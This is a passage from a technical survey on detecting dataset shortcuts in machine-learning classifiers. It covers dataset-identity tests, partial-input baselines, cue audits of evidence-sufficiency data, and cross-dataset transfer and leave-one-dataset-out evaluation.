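Each version needs a newly trained classifier, because one trained on full text may fail on altered text only because the text is unfamiliar. The drops in accuracy from removing each trace separately won't sum to the drop from removing them all, since several traces can identify the same dataset. If every question were lowercased, a classifier could still recognize Natural Questions by its missing question marks.

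Length can be a strong cue to which dataset an example comes from. According to *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), SQuAD questions average 10 words and their contexts 120, while TriviaQA questions average 15 words and their contexts 746. A classifier given only these two word counts would probably separate the datasets well.

### From photographs to web pages

The test comes from computer vision. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. The classifier correctly identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. Much of this accuracy came from the datasets' different purposes, since some contained whole scenes and others single objects. But when they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was still right 61% of the time,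 compared with 20% by chance. One dataset had a disproportionate number of side views, and another had many racing cars.

Later image datasets were much larger and supposedly more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern neural network on a million images from each of three such datasets. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images. Twenty volunteers with machine learning backgrounds averaged 45.4%, where chance was 33.3%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network can therefore easily separate datasets that experts struggle to tell apart.

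Liu and He also checked two less interesting explanations. The network might have relied on invisible artefacts, such as the level of image compression, so they shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels, which should destroy most such artefacts. A retrained network still reached 68.4% accuracy. The network might also have memorised the training images, so they divided one dataset at random into three parts. A network could learn perfectly which part each training image belonged to, with up to 10,000 images per part, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

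*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) applied the test to text used for pre-training language models. Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a language model with 160 million weights to identify the source of a passage. On six sources, which included computer code, Wikipedia and scientific papers, it was right 98.25% of the time. They found this unsurprising because code looks very different from encyclopaedia text.

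The results on similar sources are more informative. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers filtered them in similar ways. The model still told the three apart with 74.8% accuracy. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached 87.4%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

Mansour and Heckel altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and retrained the model to find out which cues it was using, and no single cue accounted for the whole result. When another language model rewrote every text sentence by sentence, accuracy fell only to 83.2%, and with a freer rewrite it fell to 79.5%. Formatting mattered more, since stripping out line breaks, list markers and extra spaces lowered accuracy to 72.4%, and a rewrite that also discouraged such formatting lowered it to 66.0%. A simpler classifier that received only word frequencies reached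 63.5%.

Some of these traces come from software rather than writers. The text extractor used for DCLM-Baseline, another web dataset, often inserts blank lines between sentences, and the model could tell that dataset from any of the other six at least 97% of the time. Question datasets could differ in the same way, even if all their passages come from Wikipedia, because their makers extracted and cleaned the text with different tools.

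Text generated by a language model can also carry traces of the dataset the model was trained on. Mansour and Heckel generated text from a single starting token with three language models, each pre-trained on a different web dataset. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched the generated text to the right dataset 89.2% of the time, almost as often as it did for original text (89.8%). A developer who adds synthetic questions from a model trained on SQuAD may therefore be adding more text recognisable as SQuAD's.

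### Conversations with language models

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) ran the test on seven collections of conversations between people and language models. These conversations are closer to question answering, since many of the messages are questions. Their classifier was a probe on a language model with 7 billion weights. They hid the assistant's replies and deleted obvious markers, such as the placeholders that one collection uses for people's names.

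The probe was 53.3% accurate at telling all seven collections apart, where chance is 14.3%. On three pairs of related collections, where chance is 50%, its accuracy ranged from 62.8% for two releases of WildChat to 86.8% for two sets of conversations that users had chosen to share.

They then varied the input on a task with three collections:

| Input | Accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| User messages, markers removed | 72.5% |
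| The same, with the assistant's replies visible | 94.2% |
| The same, with the markers restored | 78.7% |
| User messages in lower case | 71.9% |
| First user message only | 68.8% |
| Number of turns and user word count | 38.8% |
| Number of turns only | 36.4% |

Capital letters made almost no difference, and the length of a conversation revealed little about which dataset it came from. Most of that information was already in the first message, but adding the assistant's replies still helped a lot. This is a concern for answer-correctness classifiers because their input includes an answer that a particular model may have written.

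Topic did not explain much of the difference. Suh and Chang had a language model label conversations from three collections by subject, user intent and how later messages followed from earlier ones. They then selected subsets in which each pair of collections had the same mix of labels and similar lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2% on the three pairs. The labels are broad, though, so two collections with the same share of "technology" conversations could still cover different technologies.

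### Question-answering datasets

No published test of this kind appears to cover Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue together. In the nearest one, *TWEAC*, Geigle, Reimers and colleagues (2021) wanted to send each question to the system best able to answer it. They tested this without actual question-answering systems, by taking questions from ten tasks and counting a prediction as correct if it named the task the question came from. The tasks included SQuAD, HotpotQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions based on Google searches), titles of forum posts, and requests for weather reports.

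A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 64 examples per task identified the right task from the question alone 85.7% of the time, rising to 93.7% with up to 1,024 examples per task. Random guessing would give 10%. A keyword search for training questions with shared words reached 73.9% with the larger sample, so much of the information was in the vocabulary. However, the overall accuracy includes some easily recognised tasks, such as weather requests, and doesn't show how often the model confused SQuAD with HotpotQA.

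Geigle and colleagues also tested how well topic alone can identify a source, using post titles from 171 StackExchange forums, which differ mainly in subject. The model identified the right forum 62.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. It most often confused a forum about English with one for people learning English.

A classifier meant to measure something else sometimes also tests whether two datasets can be told apart. *Location-Aware Visual Question Generation with Lightweight Models* (2023) describes a BERT classifier for whether a question is engaging. It was trained on 31,098 questions from a dataset called MVQG, all labelled engaging, and 20,239 from SQuAD, all labelled not engaging. For example, "How did you celebrate your last birthday party?" is labelled engaging, and "What document was signed in 1999?" is not. Those labels may be reasonable, but because they depend only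 on which dataset a question came from, the classifier's accuracy on held-out questions is the same as its accuracy at telling MVQG from SQuAD.

Other work on question answering gives only indirect evidence. In *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, Lee, Kim and Park (2019) trained a discriminator to identify which of six datasets an example came from, including SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They were trying to stop a BERT model from encoding this information. They don't report the discriminator's accuracy, which would be hard to interpret anyway because the BERT model was trained to make the discriminator fail. *QAGAN* (2022) plots a model's internal vectors for a similar group of datasets and finds that they cluster by dataset, but the plot doesn't give an error rate.

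Answers can also identify a dataset. In *DEBUGLM* (2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights to name which of five datasets a response belonged to, and it was right about 98% of the time on average. It made no errors on WMDP, the only multiple-choice dataset of the five, where the form of the answer may have been enough to identify the dataset. When Mo and colleagues converted two of the other datasets to multiple choice and asked for a single letter, classifiers that relied on the response did very badly, because one letter gives almost no information about which dataset it belongs to.

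### From an error rate to a distance

The classifier's error rate also gives the simpler version of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, which depends on the sum of the error rates on the two datasets. With equal samples, that sum is twice the overall error rate e, so the divergence is

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2e)$$

The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2e), where e is a classifier's error rate in telling which dataset each example came from. To estimate it, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) recommends training a linear classifier or a small neural network on part of a mixed sample from both datasets and measuring e on the rest. If e = 0.05, the distance is 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. By the same formula, Suh and Chang's pairs range from about 0.5 to 1.5.

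The formula applies to two datasets at a time, so six datasets need 15 separate tests. The distance also depends on the classifier. Mansour and Heckel compared two models on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, using a smaller training set than in their main experiment. Their usual model reached 73% accuracy, while a model with 8 billion weights reached 82%. So when a weak classifier gives a small distance, a stronger one may still give a large one.

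There is some evidence that the dataset classifier's error rate predicts transfer. Suh and Chang fine-tuned language models to imitate the users in each collection, then tested how well each model predicted users' messages in the other collections, compared with a model trained on those collections. Across all 21 pairs of collections, the gap between the two models tended to be larger when the dataset classifier was more accurate (the correlation was 0.80 for one base model and 0.86 for another). But a model that imitates users has to reproduce their style, so any difference in style will increase its errors. The relationship may be much weaker for a classifier of evidence sufficiency, which could ignore style.

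### When the datasets are easy to tell apart

A high score at telling the datasets apart shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a given classifier uses it. If the base rate and the labelling rule are the same in every dataset, knowing the source doesn't help to predict the label. Even when the base rates or rules differ, the classifier may have learned to judge the passages instead.

Some differences between datasets are part of the task. HotpotQA questions usually need two passages and SQuAD questions usually need one, so a perfect multi-hop classifier would separate the two datasets almost perfectly. The reduced inputs help show whether a separation reflects the task. "What currency is used where PERSON died?" still contains one question inside another, which is a legitimate reason to call it multi-hop. If word counts and opening words separate the datasets just as well, there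 is more reason to worry that a classifier learned the dataset instead of the task. For evidence sufficiency, a developer can compare only the sufficient examples from each dataset, so any remaining difference is unlikely to come from the label.

Mansour and Heckel point out that a low score can also be misleading when datasets mix the same sources in different proportions. Suppose 70% of one dataset and 30% of another come from source A, and the rest of both comes from source B. Even a classifier that recognises A and B perfectly can name the right dataset only 70% of the time. MuSiQue could cause this problem because it was built from five other datasets. If those components have different base rates, a question-answering classifier could still use them as a shortcut. A test with the components as labels would be more likely to reveal this.

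## Testing what part of the input predicts the label

Dataset identity is only one possible shortcut. Within a single dataset, one part of the input may also predict the label. A cue-only baseline measures how well it does so by giving a classifier only that part, or a single surface feature such as the number of passages.

### Five baselines for evidence sufficiency

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the usual procedure. As in the reduced-input tests for dataset identity, a researcher trains and scores a new model on part of each example, but the model now predicts the target property. For evidence sufficiency, five baselines cover the most obvious cues:

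| Baseline | What it receives | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question without any passages | Answerable and unanswerable questions have different wording |
| Passages only | The passages without the question | The passages in the negatives differ in topic or style |
| Passage count | One number | The negatives have passages missing |
| Word overlap | The share of the question's words that appear in the passages | The negatives are off topic |
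| Answer string | Whether the reference answer appears in the passages | The negatives lack the answer itself, not just a step towards it |

The question-only and passages-only baselines need training. The other three are numbers that can serve directly as scores.

A working classifier never receives the reference answer, but it can learn to detect a phrase of the right type, such as the name of a currency. The answer-string baseline roughly estimates how well that would work. In the running example, removing the passage about Billy Giles's death in Belfast leaves "pound sterling" in the text, so this baseline would wrongly label the set sufficient.

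Word overlap needs its own test because it depends on the question and the passages together. To show how baselines can miss such cues, Feng and colleagues put one code word in each of two paired sentences and made the label depend on the combination. A model had to read both sentences to beat chance, and could then get every label right. A dataset can therefore still contain such cues even if models score at chance on the question alone and on the passages alone.

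The scores should be compared with chance (for accuracy, the share of the most common label) and with the full model's scores. An AUROC well below 0.5 is as much a warning as one well above it, because a trained classifier can learn to use the cue in reverse. If every question appears once with sufficient passages and once with insufficient ones, as in MuSiQue-Full, a question-only baseline must score exactly 0.5. Any other result means the test contains a mistake.

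For the comparison with the full model, it helps to calculate how much of the improvement over chance the cue can reach:

$$\frac{\text{cue-only score} - \text{chance}}{\text{full-model score} - \text{chance}}$$

If chance is 50%, the baseline scores 65% and the full model scores 80%, the ratio of their improvements over chance is 15/30, or one half. All of the full model's improvement could still have come from reading the passages, so the ratio doesn't show that half of it came from the cue. But if the ratio is close to 1, the full model's score is no evidence that its improvement came from reading the passages.

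### From language inference to reading comprehension

These baselines became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label was right 34.3% of the time. In parallel work, Poliak and colleagues (2018) used a different hypothesis-only model and scored 35 percentage points above the most-common-label baseline on SNLI.

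Much of this came from the workers' habits. They often contradicted a premise by writing "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. For entailed hypotheses, they tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with entailment.

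Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, and tested three full models on each group. The best model's accuracy was 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the hypothesis, although examples without a tell-tale word may also be harder for other reasons.

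*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also score well when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares some patterns.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the test to question answering. On one of the artificial tasks in the bAbI collection, a model without the passage was right 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the full model. On a task that involves filling in verbs removed from sentences in children's books, the model without the passage did slightly better than the full one (55.7% against 52.5%). Performance on the original SQuAD depended heavily on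 both the passage and the question. The full model's F1 score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the right passage and to 14.8 without the right question.

This result doesn't rule out the problem in SQuAD 2.0, because finding an answer in a passage is a different task from deciding whether there is one. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) fine-tuned BERT to predict answerability from the question alone, and compared it with question-answering systems that also received the text. One of the datasets was TyDi QA, for which native speakers of 11 languages wrote questions they wanted answered.

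| Accuracy | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Question only | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Question and text | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

On Natural Questions, a classifier that sees only the question achieves 58% of the full system's improvement over always predicting the most common label. On SQuAD 2.0, it achieves 29%. Asai and Choi suggest that SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers succeeded in making unanswerable questions look like answerable ones.

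Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) report a much higher question-only figure for SQuAD 2.0, 98.5%, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They attribute it to models picking the right answer out of a random passage, so they probably measured something other than whether models can tell if a question is answerable.

Asai and Choi also read 50 Natural Questions examples that both the question-only model and the full system had labelled correctly. About a third of the questions were too vague or weren't valid questions. Another 13% contained giveaway phrases, such as "which of the following" with no options after it, and 14% asked for lists or superlatives, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often marked this last group unanswerable because no single paragraph covered them. A vague question may be unanswerable with any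 text, so its wording is a legitimate clue. But a classifier that learns to reject requests for lists will mislabel those questions in a dataset whose passages contain the lists.

### HotpotQA questions that need only one paragraph

Each HotpotQA question is meant to require two paragraphs, so a model that reads paragraphs separately should do badly. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* with a BERT model that reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, then takes its answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. The model's F1 score was 67.1, when the best published systems scored just under 70. It still scored 52.1 when the question was cut to five words starting from the question word.

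People could also answer many of these questions with one of the two needed paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that the other describes. The students' F1 score was 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without the needed paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

They then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why:

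- 27% did need both paragraphs.
- 35% had weak distractors. One question asks what government position an actress held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any.
- 26% included more clues than necessary. One describes the founder of a company at length, but the company had only one founder.
- 8% were ordinary single-step questions.
- 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers.

This affects anyone who makes sufficiency data by deleting a "needed" paragraph from HotpotQA. In roughly a third of bridge questions (the 26% and the 8%), the paragraph with the answer is enough by itself, so deleting the other one produces an example that is labeled insufficient but is actually sufficient. For the 35% with weak distractors, the remaining text doesn't strictly establish the answer, but a reader can get it by elimination.

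Better distractors only partly stopped the model from answering questions from a single paragraph. When Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their model wrongly chose as the answer's source, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining it on similar distractors raised the score to 60.1. Trivedi and colleagues later designed MuSiQue to make questions harder to answer this way.

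### A cue audit of sufficiency data

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) checked six datasets for cues that predict sufficiency. They grouped related examples, such as a question with its original passages and the same question with a needed passage replaced. Then they calculated how often the sufficient example in a pair scored higher on a cue, counting ties as half, so chance is again 0.5.

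Three of the datasets are new here. IIRC contains questions about Wikipedia articles that give incomplete information. NeoQA asks about invented news events, and its insufficient sets are missing articles. For the last dataset, a language model wrote answerable and unanswerable questions about Wikipedia articles created after July 2026.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | Passage count | Question only | Passages only | Lowest word coverage |
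|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| IIRC | Question and passages | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.248 |
| NeoQA | Passages | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.489 |
| HotpotQA | One passage | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.941 |
| MuSiQue | Passages | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.524 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Question | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.939 |

Every dataset except NeoQA has at least one cue that scores far from chance. On MuSiQue, where the same questions appear under both labels, a classifier that never receives the question still scores 0.759. The question-only and passages-only classifiers are logistic regressions on single words and word pairs, so a fine-tuned cross-encoder might find cues that they missed.

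On IIRC, counting passages alone scores 0.891. Of the 3,653 pairs, 414 have equal counts, so the sufficient set is larger in about 83% of pairs and smaller in about 5%. Word coverage scores 0.248 (it would score 0.752 if reversed), probably because the sufficient set is usually larger and so has more chances to include a passage that shares few words with the question.

Lowest word coverage is the lowest coverage of any passage in a set. To compute a passage's coverage, each word in the question gets a weight, and rarer words get higher weights. The passage's coverage is the share of the question's total weight that belongs to words found in that passage.

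One HotpotQA question asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. If the weights are 4 for "Hefferline", 2 for "Ralph", 1 each for "psychology", "professor", "university" and "city", and 0 for the rest, they total 10. A passage saying that Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor at Columbia University covers 9 of the 10, or 0.9. A passage saying that the university is in New York City covers 0.2, so the set scores 0.2 if no other passage covers less. Replacing either of these needed passages with one about a football match, which covers nothing, lowers the set's score to 0. The cue then correctly ranks the changed set below the original, without identifying which fact is missing.

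HotpotQA is especially vulnerable to this because its makers used keyword search to choose the original distractors, which therefore share words with the question. Chen and colleagues took their replacement passages from other questions. The typical replacement covered 4.6% of the question's weight, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced, and it was the worst passage in its set 94% of the time.

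They then added the same unrelated passages to both sides of each pair. With 20 extra passages, both sides usually had the same worst passage, so they tied in 97.9% of pairs and the cue's score dropped from 0.941 to 0.510. But the replacement passage was still in the set, and the passages-only classifier, retrained on the longer sets, scored 0.743, compared with 0.763 before. Padding therefore lowered the cue's score without removing the problem from the data.

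For SQuAD 2.0, the choice of negatives matters most. The share of a question's words found in the passage scored 0.993 when Chen and colleagues paired each passage with unrelated questions as negatives, but 0.573 when the negatives were unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written about the same passage. A developer who makes negatives by shuffling questions and passages can expect nearly perfect results from a classifier that only counts shared words.

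The answer string is a strong cue to the label in MuSiQue. Only 1,796 of its 8,000 pairs have the string in both the sufficient and the insufficient set. If every sufficient set contains it, as it should, a rule that only checks for the string would score about 0.89. Insufficient sets may lack it so often because excluding every passage that mentions an intermediate answer, such as "Belfast", usually excludes the passage for the next step too.

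Questions that reveal their labels are hard to filter out. Chen and colleagues filtered their Wikipedia questions three times, each time removing the 8% of groups whose labels were easiest to predict from the question alone. The question-only classifier still scored 0.656 on the remaining questions.

### Surface cues in answers

Answer-correctness classifiers receive a proposed answer, and that answer alone can be enough to predict the label. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited benchmarks for truthfulness and related tasks using only six features of the text to be judged. The features measure negation, hedging, length and vocabulary variety, and can be computed without reading the question.

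On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, a logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of answers correctly, where chance is 50%. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negative words are partly a legitimate signal, because the right response to a question about a misconception is often "no". But a classifier trained on these answers may learn to label any sentence containing "no" as true.

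HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, was far worse, with the six features reaching an AUROC of 0.973. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. Problems like this can spread when benchmarks share material. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features scored 0.971 on those. By contrast, the features scored close to chance on BoolQ (0.525) and on PIQA (0.509), a test of common sense about physical objects.

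### Whether the full model uses the cue

As with dataset identity, finding a cue doesn't prove that a model trained on the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make the comparison with a person learning the task. Someone who never sees the premises has to learn the tell-tale words, but someone who sees the whole input may learn to do the task properly.

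They tested this on RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI and a related dataset. They took examples that simpler models could label from the hypothesis alone or from individual words, and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. The sentence with the suspected cue stayed the same, so a model that relied on that cue would have kept its old answer. For seven of the eight kinds of edit, RoBERTa gave the new correct label 75% to 90% of the time. For the eighth, which turned a neutral example into an entailed one, it did so 42% of the time. So the models mostly used the context, even though a hypothesis-only model was right on 70% of SNLI.

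Elazar and colleagues automated a similar test. For SQuAD 2.0, they replaced the passage with one from a randomly chosen example and counted how often a model that had given an answer switched to "no answer". Twelve fine-tuned models switched 97.6% to 99.5% of the time. On MultiNLI, a language-inference dataset, the same kinds of model switched only 46.9% to 81.8% of the time when given a random premise.

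Passing this test on SQuAD shows that a model uses the passage, but the model could still be counting the words that the passage shares with the question. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can pass this way because a random passage won't share many words with the question. Chen and colleagues' result of 0.993 for word overlap shows how well this would work.

A stricter test changes the cue but keeps the correct answer the same. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used this test on a different task, in which models identify the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one benchmark, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. Language models fine-tuned on this data found at least 99.7% of the faulty steps. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the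 share found by the fine-tuned models fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. For models given only instructions, without fine-tuning, it fell by at most 9 points.

They also checked whether the added text had simply made the task harder. It lowered one model's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and lowered the score of a classifier that couldn't detect where the reasoning stopped by 9 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the cue the models had learned in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models rarely chose the step that was now the last one with reasoning. They depended on the cue without following it in any simple way, so counting how often their answers moved with it would have missed this dependence.

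Namjoo and colleagues reversed the cues by having a language model write 131 pairs of answers in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each a logistic regression on the output of an unchanged language or embedding model, so the classifiers are closer to probes than to fine-tuned cross-encoders. On the reversed pairs, five of the nine chose the true answer less than half the time. The worst, built on Llama-3.2-3B, chose it 26.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% on pairs written without regard to the cues. Training it on TruthfulQA without the most revealing pairs raised its accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

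When changing the cue isn't practical, a developer can check the model on examples where the cue predicts the wrong label. On another of Xu and Gao's benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier that read one step at a time each got 82 of 163 cases right, but only 36 of those were the same cases. GPT-4.1 correctly classified 46 of the 81 cases that the word-based classifier got wrong, so it was clearly doing something else, despite the identical scores.

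The equivalent test for evidence sufficiency keeps only pairs whose two evidence sets match on the cue. Chen and colleagues' scorer, RINSE, scores 0.926 on all IIRC pairs and 0.773, still well above chance, on those with equal passage counts. But matching one cue can leave another in place. When Chen and colleagues matched NeoQA pairs by the number of supporting passages, the sufficient set had fewer passages overall in 831 of the 832 pairs.

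## Holding out whole datasets

Reduced inputs and cue-only baselines reveal only the cues that somebody thinks to test. Training a classifier on some datasets and testing it on another is less specific, but it can expose reliance on cues that nobody has identified. If a cue works only in the training datasets, relying on it will lower the score on the new one.

### Why a random split of pooled data isn't enough

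Developers who pool several datasets usually shuffle the pool, train on most of it and test on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, so that every example is in the test part once. Both procedures can catch a classifier that memorised individual examples. Neither can catch one that learned dataset identity, because shuffling puts every dataset on both sides in the same proportions. In the earlier notation, with text x, label y and dataset d,

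$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y, d) = P_{\text{test}}(x, y, d)$$

apart from sampling error. Any rule that predicts the label from the source in training therefore works just as well in the test. In the earlier pool with base rates of 80% and 20%, the rule that answers by source is right 80% of the time on both sides of the split. A larger test set would only measure that 80% more precisely.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted pneumonia in children's chest X-rays using only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, and not its pixels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation on the training pool, but 0.496, which is chance, on the official test split. If a researcher had merged the two parts and split them again at random, training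 and test images could have shared the same predictive file properties, and the problem would have been much harder to notice.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how well a classifier trained on each dataset does on every other. To build one for K datasets:

1. Give all the datasets the same input format and the same definition of the target property. Divide each into training, validation and test parts.
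2. Train a classifier on one dataset's training part, using only that dataset's validation part to choose settings.
3. Without changing the classifier, score it on the test parts of all K datasets. These scores form one row.
4. Repeat for the other datasets.

For K datasets, this takes K training runs and produces K² scores. Six datasets need six runs, or 18 if each run is repeated with three random seeds. Of the 36 scores, the six on the diagonal are within-dataset results and the other 30 measure transfer.

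*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports such a matrix for detectors of hallucinations by BioMistral-7B, a medical language model. Detecting hallucinations is similar to judging whether an answer is correct. MedMCQA and MedQA contain medical exam questions, while both versions of PubMedQA contain questions about research abstracts.

| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, artificial | PubMedQA, labelled |
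|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, labelled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The detector with the best score on its own dataset, 0.95, scores 0.47 on MedQA, the lowest score in the table. The MedQA detector does better on artificial PubMedQA than on MedQA itself, but this isn't evidence of perfect transfer, because the artificial PubMedQA questions are easier for these detectors. A detector trained on them scores 0.95 instead of 0.77. A transfer score is therefore best compared with the diagonal score in the same column, which comes from the same test questions.

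The diagonal averages 0.80 and the other cells average 0.60. Among those other cells, transfer between related datasets (the two exams, or the two versions of PubMedQA) averages 0.69, while transfer between an exam and PubMedQA, in either direction, averages 0.56.

The two averages are still useful for comparing methods. On four question-answering benchmarks, *TriLens* (2026) reports that a new hallucination probe has a mean AUROC of 0.907 on the diagonal and 0.848 off it. The corresponding figures are 0.825 and 0.738 for one older probe, and 0.778 and 0.678 for another. The new probe scores higher within datasets, and its AUROC drops less when it is tested on a different dataset.

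### Leave-one-dataset-out

Most developers with six datasets would train on all six. Leave-one-dataset-out estimates how such a classifier would do on a seventh:

1. Set one dataset aside completely, including its training and validation parts.
2. Train on the remaining K − 1 datasets and make all choices using only those.
3. Score the classifier on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once, and report the K scores separately as well as their average.
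5. For comparison, train one more classifier on the training parts of all K datasets and score it on each test part. The score on each left-out dataset should come from the same test examples.

Like the matrix, this takes K training runs, plus one for the comparison, but each run is longer. With six datasets of equal size, each run trains on five datasets, five times as much data as a run for the matrix. The difference matters little for a probe but a lot for a fine-tuned cross-encoder. Capping the size of each dataset also helps keep the largest from dominating training.

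The choice of datasets fixes the folds, so the scores don't depend on the luck of a random split. They still aren't directly comparable, because base rates can differ between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which applies the procedure to facial movements in video, finds that one movement's base rate ranges from 7.0% to 66.3% across datasets. Each score should therefore appear next to its dataset's base rate. A dataset that contains only positives or only negatives has no AUROC of its own.

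The two designs can lead to different conclusions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to judge whether an answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but training on several datasets jointly raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned language models with at least a billion weights. So a single classifier may still work on all the datasets even if the matrix is full of poor scores. The matrix does show which pairs fail, which an average over left-out datasets can't. For example, if a classifier trained on MuSiQue-Full does badly on Natural Questions and vice versa, an obvious possible cause is that the two datasets have different rules for scattered evidence.

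### When to hold out a whole family

Leaving out one dataset is too easy a test if a closely related dataset remains in the training data. MuSiQue is partly built from SQuAD and Natural Questions, so a stricter test on MuSiQue would leave all three out of training. Datasets can also be related in how they were built, even if they share no text.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a relationship in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained answerability probes on six datasets, two of which include questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" The makers of both sets took the answerable questions from existing factual question sets and wrote the unanswerable ones separately. A classifier that used only word frequencies, trained on either set, scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the second set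 reproduces the first one's problem instead of controlling for it. Holding out one set while keeping the other in training would have produced a score that looked like good transfer.

Leaving out a whole subject area can lower accuracy only slightly more than leaving out one dataset. In *SeLMRoute*, Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026) trained a router that chooses one of 20 language models for each query. The chosen models' average accuracy was 72.08% when every dataset was represented in training, 67.02% when one dataset was left out, and 65.66% when a whole subject area, such as mathematics, was left out. With a general text embedding as input instead, the two hold-outs gave almost the same result, 67.29% and 67.31%. The larger loss came from leaving out even one dataset, which made the router less accurate than always using the best single model (69.23%, chosen with hindsight).

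Whether to hold out one dataset or a whole family of similar ones depends on where the classifier will be used. A developer whose system will search a company's internal documents has no training dataset from that source or a similar one, so holding out a family is closer to the real situation. If the new questions will resemble one of the training datasets, holding out only that dataset is a fairer test.

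### The gap for classifiers of malicious prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the usual split with leave-one-dataset-out for classifiers that tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The main classifiers were logistic-regression probes. The data comprised 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, and 47% of the samples were malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the hold-out test, which left 17.

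| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
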